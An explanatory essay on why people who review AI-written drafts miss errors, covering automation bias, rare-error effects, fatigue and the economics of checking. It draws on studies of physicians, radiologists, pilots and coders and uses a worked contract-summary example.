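Familiarity with AI doesn't necessarily protect people from these effects. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), by Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, three academic researchers who knew the study's purpose judged answers from four chatbots over three rounds. They tended to give higher ratings to long answers with many references, even when the references were poor or irrelevant. They also confused criteria they were supposed to rate separately, such as correctness and depth.

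The last round used questions about things that don't exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, then listed changes to UNESCO's policy anyway. None of the evaluators reported the problem.

Oliveira and colleagues conclude that fluent, well-structured answers made errors harder to recognise. Their study can't show that fluency was the cause, because it had only three evaluators, all from the research team, and no plainer versions of the same answers for comparison. It is best read as a detailed account of how knowledgeable people can overlook such errors. Gemini answered one question about delayed buses in 1,551 words and LeChat answered it in 386, so an evaluator who valued detail might have preferred Gemini's answer for its length alone.

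### Headings, tables and colour

There is much less evidence on layout than on prose. Kim and colleagues kept every answer to one paragraph because ChatGPT's normal answers varied so much in length and use of lists. Steyvers and colleagues varied length and wording but not layout. Oliveira and colleagues thought formal structure made answers seem more complete, but they couldn't separate its effect from that of length and the number of references.

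Some features of presentation affect trust, mostly by lowering it. In the experiment on health information, readers trusted text with shouting capitals less, in addition to any trust lost through spelling errors. Li and Aral tested highlighting that marked how certain the AI was about parts of its answer, with green for high certainty and orange for low. It made people trust the answer less, even when some of the highlighting was green. Neither result shows that ordinary headings or a neat table would make people trust a text more.

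A table might even make some errors easier to catch. If the contract summary had a row reading "Cap on yearly price rises: 5.3%", a reviewer could easily find the figure and compare it with the contract. But a row reading "Termination: 30 days after notice of material breach" would leave out the chance to remedy the breach, and few readers expect a table cell to include every condition in a clause.

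## Automation bias: why people accept a machine's draft

The purchasing manager may also check the contract summary less carefully because a machine wrote it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It is closely related to *complacency*, which means monitoring a machine too little because it usually works.

Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. People make a *commission error* when they act on wrong output. The manager would make one by budgeting for a 5.3% price rise when the contract was there to check. People make an *omission error* when they miss something the machine didn't flag. If the manager asked the model to list every unusual clause and it omitted an automatic renewal, the manager would probably not look for one.

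### Students in a simulated cockpit

Both terms come from aviation research in the 1990s. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment with 80 students and a simple flight simulator. According to Aviation Today (2000), the results should alarm cockpit designers.

Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, gives the details. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map never were. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction at 6 others. The table shows the averages per student:

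| Measure | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, of the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, and all but one student followed at least one, even though the correct information was on the same screen.

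But the aid also raised the total number of correct responses. Relying on it was a good policy on average, though it led people wrong in the few events where it failed. A manager who accepts everything in the contract summary is in a similar position, since 98% of the details are right.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. For example, when someone operates a joystick while an automated aid monitors gauges, the joystick needs constant attention and the aid seems to be taking care of the gauges, so the person checks them less often. Similarly, a manager with a full inbox may check an AI-written contract summary less closely because it looks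 finished.

Skitka's results fit this account only partly. Students with the aid did no better with the joystick and reported putting in as much effort, so it isn't clear how they used the spare attention. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Some of the effect may therefore come from people feeling that the machine is now responsible for the job.

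People can also look at the right evidence and still misread it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of airline-type cockpits fly simulated flights, and found that when the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember cues they had expected but that hadn't been there. A reviewer might similarly feel sure they had seen 5.3% in the contract when it wasn't there.

### How trust grows, and how a draft changes the task

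When a machine has been right many times, it is reasonable to expect it to be right again. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

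A system that was wrong 30% of the time from the start would get 10 in a row right only about 3% of the time, so the radiologists had good reason to trust it when the errors began. All of them saw the same opening run of correct answers, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed to their later mistakes.

A run of correct details reveals much less about rare errors than about common ones. If 2% of a model's details are wrong, a manager who compares 10 of them with the contract has an 82% chance of finding all 10 right. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance is 99%. Ten correct details therefore do little to distinguish a model that averages four errors in a 200-detail summary from one that usually makes none. At the 2% rate, the manager would have to compare about 150 details to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

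A finished draft also changes what the manager has to do. Someone writing a summary from scratch has to find the price cap in the contract, because otherwise there is nothing to write. Someone reviewing a draft can leave "5.3%" where it is. The question is no longer "What is the cap?" but "Do I have any reason to object to 5.3%?", and a plausible figure in a fluent sentence provides none. (Some review procedures try to restore the first question by making reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's.)

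Correcting a machine's draft also takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably.

### Physicians and drafted replies

The simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians missed about two thirds of the faulty AI-drafted replies to patients, comes close to everyday review of AI text. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists what was wrong with the four faulty drafts among the 18:

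- One misspelled the name of a medication.
- Another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- A third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- The last treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug, when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

Unlike the wrong price cap, these errors could have been caught by a physician without an original document to compare. The misspelling was visible on the page, and the vaccination advice conflicted with guidance that a primary care physician might be expected to know. The warning signs for the other two were in the patient's message. The draft about the child read like a sensible answer to a more common problem, much as the faulty termination clause reads like an ordinary one.

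At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the child's condition. Between seven and nine sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four physicians per draft edited the reply but left the error in. A person can improve the tone of a reply without asking whether the diagnosis is right, so an edited draft may look as though someone has checked it when no one has.

The physicians thought highly of the drafts, although more than a fifth contained a significant error. After the task, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. The PcMED Project adds that 70% considered them accurate.

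Biro and colleagues suggest that the mostly correct drafts may have lowered the physicians' vigilance. They also mention confirmation bias, workload and a failure to consider other diagnoses once the draft had offered a plausible one. The experiment had no comparison group, so it couldn't test any of these explanations. Some physicians would presumably have missed the blood clot while writing their own replies, and some would have missed the same errors in a colleague's draft. Without knowing how many, no one can say how much of the two-thirds miss rate was due to automation bias rather than ordinary oversight.

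### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Randomised trials can come closer to an answer by giving some people good advice and others bad. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The trial's registration on MedPath describes these errors as subtle yet clinically significant.

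Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers for diagnosis, supporting evidence and next steps. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

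Those averages include the three cases whose recommendations were sound. If there was no loss in those cases, the loss in the other three was about twice the average, or roughly 28 points on the main score and 37 on the first-choice diagnosis. The losses occurred even though consulting the AI was optional. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted it.

However, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice, so part of the gap may exist because the group given wrong advice missed out on help, rather than because it was misled. An earlier simulation with 223 healthcare professionals also measured how they performed unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that correct AI recommendations in that simulation made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect ones reduced accuracy to significantly below the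 unaided level.

Gaube and colleagues gave people medical advice written entirely by humans but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice in that study lowered accuracy whichever label it had. This suggests that some of what researchers call automation bias is a readiness to follow advice in general. A manager might accept 5.3% just as easily from a trainee's summary, though a trainee would probably make other, more visible mistakes.

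### What expertise and training change

The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows both the value of experience and its limits. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists put in the right category:

| Radiologists' experience | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

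The three groups performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated. A real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would also probably soon lose its users.

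Other work also finds that expertise protects against automation bias. A small breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found that training level had a marked protective effect, though the researchers want larger studies to confirm it. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts doing tasks that matched their work. Many of the studies that found the bias used online workers judging things they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. When the bias did appear among experts doing realistic tasks, it was much weaker.

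The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. That is a fair objection to the online studies, but it applies less to the Pakistani physicians. They were working in their own profession, although the patients were fictitious.

The effect of AI training is harder to judge, because all the physicians in the 2025 trial had received 20 hours of it. The results show that the training didn't remove the problem, but not whether it reduced it. Skitka tested training more directly in a second flight experiment with 144 students. Those who learned about commission and omission errors beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the 6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with the usual training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Telling students that they must verify every instruction, or adding the word "Verify" to each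 one on the screen, had no reliable effect.

The difference between the two kinds of error makes sense, because a trained person can check a wrong instruction but has nothing to prompt them when the aid fails to announce an event. In the contract summary, a manager who had learned about automation bias might look up the 5.3%, but would find it harder to notice a missing exception. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports the same difficulty with AI-generated clinical notes, where reviewers have to recognise what is absent.

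More specific warnings may do better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Three other language models produced the ratings. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

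The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the ratings together, so it can't show which helped. The ratings seem more likely to have helped, because physicians could use them to decide which cases to check again. With only a general accuracy figure, a reviewer wouldn't know which of 200 details to compare with the contract.

### When people reject good advice

The opposite of automation bias is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public, and found that participants in both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The rates of following incorrect advice were 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The experiment looked only at commission errors, so it did not measure what people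 miss when the machine gives no advice.

Clinicians also seem less trusting in practice than Biro's simulation would suggest. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 healthcare professionals in New York used 19.4% of AI drafts overall between October 2023 and August 2024. The system also drafted replies to many messages that nobody answered, so low use doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians read the drafts and judged them inadequate. But *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low adoption in real-world pilots, and a nearly universal need for edits before sending.

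Human review can also remove many errors. *For the record* cites work in which review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But misheard speech often produces words that make no sense in context, and those are easier to catch than a plausible wrong dose.

Earlier research on simple algorithms found that people may stop using a tool after seeing it make even a minor mistake, and that they punish it more harshly than they would a human adviser. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment on how 577 American adults responded to errors by a generative AI tool that drew diagrams from written prompts.

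Each participant first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants guessed whether each attempt would succeed, then saw the result. Next, they wrote prompts for new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it succeeded. A higher bid meant they were more willing to rely on it.

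The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to lower bids more, because they are more surprising. But the average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 after hard ones, a difference that could have been due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, only people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI seemed to mind easy failures more.

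People bid less for the tool when they had seen it fail more often, but only slightly less. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had just seen, a chance to use it would be worth 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five in ten. The value fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only 6. By this measure, people who had seen a good tool bid far too little, while those who had seen a poor one bid close to what it was worth. The comparison is rough because success in the second part also depended on the participants' own prompts, and they may have doubted their ability to write them.

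The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias also seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots answerable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Those pilots may just have been more conscientious, so a firm can't assume that adding a signature line for the reviewer will have the same result.

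### Errors that never reduce trust

Anthis and colleagues showed participants every failure, and trust fell as failures increased. But a reviewer who doesn't notice the wrong price cap will see the summary as another good one, and may even trust the next one more.

Suppose the manager reads 20 summaries, each with four subtle errors. As in the earlier example, the manager has a 5% chance of noticing an error by reading alone, and comparing a detail with the contract reveals an error 80% of the time. The table shows what happens as the manager compares fewer details:

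| Share of details compared | Errors noticed, of 80 | Summaries that seem perfect, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 12 |
| None | 4 | 16 |

The model is equally unreliable in every row. But a manager who checks 30% of the details might decide after a few good summaries that 10% is enough. More summaries would then seem perfect, which would appear to justify checking only 10%, and perhaps even less. Gross errors would interrupt this cycle because the manager would see them without checking. Subtle errors can let it continue until someone outside the process, such as the supplier, points one out.

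The numbers are invented, and no experiment seems to have tested this exact point. A direct test would give people equally flawed drafts, make the errors easy to notice for some and hard for others, and track how much each group checked over several weeks. Anthis and colleagues propose making the *pattern* of errors harder to learn, which they expect would reduce reliance. That would test something different, because their participants would still see that the tool had failed.

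The results of Biro's simulation are consistent with the idea. Most of the physicians missed most of the errors, and most then called the drafts safe. But nobody measured their trust in AI drafts before the task, so it may already have been high.

Skitka's first experiment is a reason to be cautious about attributing automation bias to trust. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it estimated 81% on average. They underestimated its reliability and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Similarly, a reviewer can distrust AI in general, and say so, but still not open the contract to check clause 12.

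The manager can at least record the model's error rate more accurately by counting only the details they checked. Comparing 60 of the 200 details in one summary would turn up about one error on average, a rate of 1.7%, which is close to the true 2%. Dividing that one error by all 200 details would give 0.5%, because it would count the 140 unchecked details as correct.

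## Rare errors, tired reviewers and the cost of each check

A manager who checks fewer details after every good summary may just be tired. *Verification fatigue* is a decline in how much or how carefully people check after they have already checked a lot. But even a rested reviewer can miss errors because they are rare, or skip a check because it seems to take more effort than it saves.

These causes look much the same from the outside. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether people disagree with an AI agent less often over time. If a manager's queries fell from ten a week to two, this measure would show the drop but not the reason for it. The manager might be tired, used to summaries without errors, or convinced that most details aren't worth the time to check. The model might also have improved. A break should help a tired manager but would do little for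 one who is used to finding no errors.

### Missing what is seldom there

Airport screeners and radiologists look for things that usually aren't there. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested whether rarity alone makes people miss them. Participants searched pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, as Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). Researchers have since found this *low-prevalence effect* in searches for road hazards, in mammograms and in pictures of skin lesions, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

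People may miss rare targets because they need more evidence before reporting one (a stricter response criterion), or because they give up sooner. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that as targets became rarer, people's criterion became stricter and they also took less time to decide that a picture contained no target. Eye-tracking studies support the second explanation, since they show that people look directly at fewer objects when targets are rare (*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*).

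In a contract review, a manager who gives up sooner compares fewer details with the contract, which lowers *s* in the formula for catching an error. One with a stricter criterion for flagging errors may find 5.3% slightly odd but not flag it.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's criterion for reporting a target was about 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and the researchers could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

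The shift was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Office reviewers seldom hear whether they missed something, so Caruso and colleagues would probably expect a weaker effect in offices. But a manager who compares details with a contract gets a kind of feedback, because the details nearly always match.

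### A stricter criterion can be sensible

As errors become rarer, a reviewer may be right to want stronger evidence before flagging one. Peh and colleagues take a rule from signal detection theory in which the evidence a reviewer needs rises with the ratio of right details to wrong ones.

Suppose that a reviewer reads a summary without the contract and gets a sense of how suspicious each detail looks. On some scale, correct details average 0 and wrong ones average 2, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Suppose also that the stake in catching a wrong detail is 20 times the stake in leaving a right one alone. The rule then gives these results:

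| Share of details that are wrong | How many times more probable the evidence must be under an error | Errors queried | Correct details queried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 85% | 16% |
| 0.5% | 9.95 | 44% | 1.6% |

The reviewer is equally perceptive in both rows and cares just as much about errors. Rarity alone cuts the detection rate by nearly half, but the reviewer also raises about a tenth as many false alarms. The numbers are invented, but they show that a detection rate can fall without anyone becoming careless.

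The calculation applies when the manager only reads, without checking the contract, and the evidence is ambiguous. Once the contract is open at the right clause, the difference between 3.5% and 5.3% is obvious and the criterion hardly matters. The rarity of errors would then matter earlier, by making the manager less likely to open the contract.

### Quick fingers and wandering minds

Some researchers doubt that people fail to see rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, birds, clothing, fruit and vegetables. Half of them could press a key during the next picture to reverse their last answer.

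| Pictures containing a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With corrections, the remaining rise from 4% to 10% could have been chance. So many of the misses were slips by people who had got into the habit of pressing "absent" and noticed the tool a moment too late. On average, they spent under three seconds on each picture.

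Rapid responding explains misses better in fast tasks than in slow ones. Fleck and Mitroff note that a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and they doubt that haste explains misses there. They cite a large radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* didn't find the effect either, even in novices, though its task may have been too easy to show it. However, the pooled studies show no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

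People read contract summaries at a pace much closer to a radiologist's than to three seconds a picture. A manager who spends a minute on a paragraph won't miss an error through a slip of the finger.

Wandering attention is a more plausible problem for slow readers. For *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) ran an online experiment in which 60 people searched for a coloured T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked people whether they had been thinking about the task or something else.

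People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in several of the analyses, their minds wandered more when targets were rare. Mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect in most of the analyses. The paper's title slightly overstates its conclusion, since Dewis and colleagues think rarity probably has some direct effect too.

They also found that people took longer to decide that a display was empty when their minds were elsewhere. So spending an hour on a summary doesn't prove that the manager paid attention for the whole hour. The manager may have spent part of it rereading the same clause while thinking about something else.

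### Rare errors in text

All of those experiments used pictures. The closest evidence from reading is *Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010), which varied how common faulty questions were. People were better at catching the errors when there were more of them, but they still overlooked many. The result fits a change of criterion, but it could also mean that people read more carefully once they had seen a few faults.

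This suggests that detection rates from such experiments probably overstate how often reviewers catch rarer errors. Half of Speckmann and Unkelbach's questions were faulty, compared with 2% of the details in the contract summary.

Any particular kind of error is rarer still. In a study of people playing a game of spotting illegal items, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection fell steadily as the logarithm of an item's frequency decreased. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain some of the gap.

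If contract review works the same way, a manager who often finds wrong figures may get good at finding wrong figures and still miss the one dropped "unless" in a thousand clauses. (Planting test errors helps mainly with the kinds planted, as Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues found with pictures in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).)

### Fewer errors left, but a larger share missed

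A better model makes errors rarer, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. It can still leave the final text more accurate. The number of errors left after review is

**errors left = details × error rate × (1 − detection rate)**

Take 10,000 details, which is 50 summaries the size of the manager's. The detection rates below are illustrative:

| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
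| Error rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Errors before review | 500 | 50 |
| Detection rate | 70% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 350 | 20 |
| Errors left | 150 | 30 |

The share of errors that reviewers miss doubles from 30% to 60%, but the number that reach the supplier falls by four fifths. Someone who looked only at the detection rate would conclude that the process had got worse, even though fewer errors reach the supplier, which is what matters to the buyer.

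If detection drops from 70% to 40%, the model's error rate has to fall by more than half for fewer errors to get past reviewers. If it fell only by half, to 2.5%, the model would make 250 errors and reviewers would miss 150, the same number as before.

The gain can also disappear if people use the better model for more work. If the firm produces 250 summaries instead of 50, each one still has fewer errors on average than with the old model, but the total rises from 30 back to 150.

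If 30 errors fall at random across 50 reviewed summaries, about 45% of the summaries still contain at least one.

Counting errors also treats them as equally harmful. If the better model no longer makes the obvious mistakes but still makes the subtle ones, its 30 errors could do more damage on average than the original 150. For example, a reviewer might catch a missing clause before the contract is signed but overlook a reversed termination right.

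### Does checking get worse with time?

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they have just started checking. Detection also falls as a monitoring task goes on, an effect called the *vigilance decrement*. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth measured it in 1948, in research prompted by wartime radar operators who missed signals. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a plain dial in small, regular steps and had to report occasional double steps. They missed more of them after the first half hour.

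The double step in Mackworth's test lasts only a moment, so anyone who looks away misses it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in medical screening, the image stays in view until the expert moves on. A contract summary also stays in view, so a reviewer whose attention drifts can reread the paragraph, provided they realise that it drifted. Mackworth's result is therefore a reason to suspect that long review sessions cause misses, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be.

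In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked people whether short news items were real or fake and whether a person or a machine had written them. Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items and declined after about 30, a drop the researchers attributed to cognitive fatigue.

The finding is weak. The paper reports 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, but also says that everyone judged at least five items, which would make at least 5,270 judgments. One of the figures must be wrong. Only people who chose to continue could reach item 30, and they may have differed from those who stopped. People also increasingly called items fake after about 30 items. In a contract review, the equivalent would be a tired manager who queries too much, whereas the usual worry is that tired reviewers let errors through.

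Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied a task closer to ordinary supervision. An AI coding agent wrote short programs for 36 people, who had to decide when each program was ready to hand over. In two of each person's six tasks, the program passed the visible checks but missed one of the written requirements. These hidden defects are much like subtle errors, since people could find them only by reading the code against the requirements or running their own tests.

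People found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. They did better as the session went on, fixing 28% in the first half and 51% in the second, which would be surprising if fatigue had been the main problem. Between the halves, they saw how their first three programs had done, so feedback or practice may have outweighed any tiredness. Six short tasks are also much less work than a week of reviewing.

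People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. The 10.8 minutes include the time it took to repair the code, so the difference doesn't prove that longer checking works. In 79% of the tasks where people missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so high confidence was not a reliable sign that they had caught it.

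The sharpest drop in the experiment came after a single correct program and had little to do with the length of the session. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a program that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that. If the finding holds up, one good result may be enough to make people relax, which is far too quick for fatigue to be the cause.

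### What one check is worth

Some people choose to check AI output less carefully. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described checking more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time or had seen the tool do well. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Another would not use AI output directly for a high-value task but was less strict about other tasks. Others said that when they were busy they might stop checking without noticing, so people don't always check less on purpose.

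Deliberate or not, the saving can be reasonable. On average,

**value of a check = chance that the detail is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × cost of the error**

Suppose an undetected error costs $500, and comparing a detail with its source takes 45.8 seconds and catches 80% of errors. If the reviewer's time costs $120 an hour, each check costs $1.53.

| Chance that the detail is wrong | Value of the check | Price of the check | Gain or loss |
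|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2.00 | $1.53 | gain of $0.47 |
| 0.1% | $0.40 | $1.53 | loss of $1.13 |

The check pays for itself if more than about 0.38% of details are wrong. Comparing all 200 details in a summary would take just over two and a half hours and cost $305. It would save an average of $400 at the higher error rate and $80 at the lower one. At the lower rate, checking everything would waste the firm's money, so a reviewer who skipped most of the checks would be acting in the firm's interest.

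That conclusion depends heavily on the $500, which is an average. The wrong price cap would cost the buyer 18,000 in the first year. If the contract is in dollars, checking the cap is worth $14.40 even when only one detail in a thousand is wrong. Checking the spelling of the supplier's street might be worth a fraction of a cent. A reviewer who sensibly limits their checks would still look up the cap every time, but a tired one might skip it along with everything else.

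A better display can also lower the cost of each check. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that people missed small but important errors in a long list of an AI agent's steps, and that a redesigned display cut the time they spent finding errors. If a check took 10 seconds instead of 45.8, it would cost 33 cents and be worth doing at either error rate.

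A reviewer may misjudge whether a check is worthwhile, partly because the reviewer spends the time while somebody else bears most of the loss. An employee who expects to suffer a tenth of the damage, through a reprimand or a lost bonus, would value the check at $0.20 rather than $2.00 at the higher error rate. Skipping the check would then be reasonable for the employee, even though it would be bad for the firm.

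The reviewer also doesn't know whether the error rate is 0.5% or 0.1%, and can't learn much about rare errors from a run of correct details. A reviewer who checks all 200 details in a summary, with an 80% chance of spotting each error, will find nothing wrong 45% of the time if the rate is 0.5% and 85% of the time if it is 0.1%. After finding no errors in one or two summaries, the reviewer could stop checking in good faith even though the model's output was still worth checking.

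The formula also leaves out what the reviewer learns from checking. Each check gives the reviewer a slightly better idea of the error rate, so a few checks can be worth doing even when each one loses money on its own.

### Thousands of messages

Extra minutes of checking add up across a hospital. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used records from Stanford Health Care covering three months from October 2024. After cleaning, the data contained 146,681 patient messages with both an AI draft and a clinician's final reply, or roughly 1,600 a day. Checking each draft for one more minute would take more than 2,400 hours in total. However, not every clinician will have read the draft, and those in the New York study used fewer than a fifth of theirs.

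It is unclear whether AI drafts save doctors time. A July 2026 Dartmouth press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, warns that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. It describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinicians. The underlying paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), supports a narrower claim.

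The researchers used nearly all of the 146,000 conversations for training and tested the drafts on three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. For each message, an automated judge compared the AI draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence, and counted what the clinician would have to add and delete. The judge agreed with human annotators 96% of the time.

By this measure, the best models would reduce clinicians' editing by 25% to 26%, leaving about three quarters of the work. For the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure comes from the set of 100 messages, which were partly synthetic. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses in the press release that a draft brings a substantial benefit only if clinicians have to edit less than 30% of it.

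But the measure probably exaggerates how much a real clinician would edit. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it saved only 24%. Clinicians evidently write different replies to the same message, but a busy one might accept a colleague's or a model's draft without changing three quarters of it. So a low score doesn't mean that a draft is full of mistakes.

Some of the differences matter for safety. Without special prompting or training, the models asked about symptoms in about 2% of their drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of their replies. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, and clinicians in 34% of replies. In one example from the press release, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might call for a change of diet, while the physician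 asked whether she could be pregnant. The draft had no obvious errors, and a clinician who only polished its wording would have sent it.

Seegmiller and colleagues didn't measure how long editing took or how many errors clinicians missed, and the hospital wasn't using the models for live messages. Doctors who work with Burdick say that AI drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages, but this is their impression, and the team plans to measure the time directly. The analysis is good evidence that drafts often need work, but it doesn't show whether that work wears reviewers out.

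### Errors that reached clients and boards

Many people in finance suspect that AI errors are already getting through. Macabacus, which sells software to finance teams, surveyed its own users for a report published in September 2026. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reports that 62% believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Of those, 46% answered "probably, but no one noticed". The other 38% of respondents were confident no such error had occurred.

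The headline presents a belief as a fact and counts individual respondents as firms. It also includes errors that may have reached no one beyond a manager in the same firm. Macabacus sells tools to the people it is warning, so it has an interest in the result. Randall gives the number of users the company surveyed (75,000) but not the number who answered.

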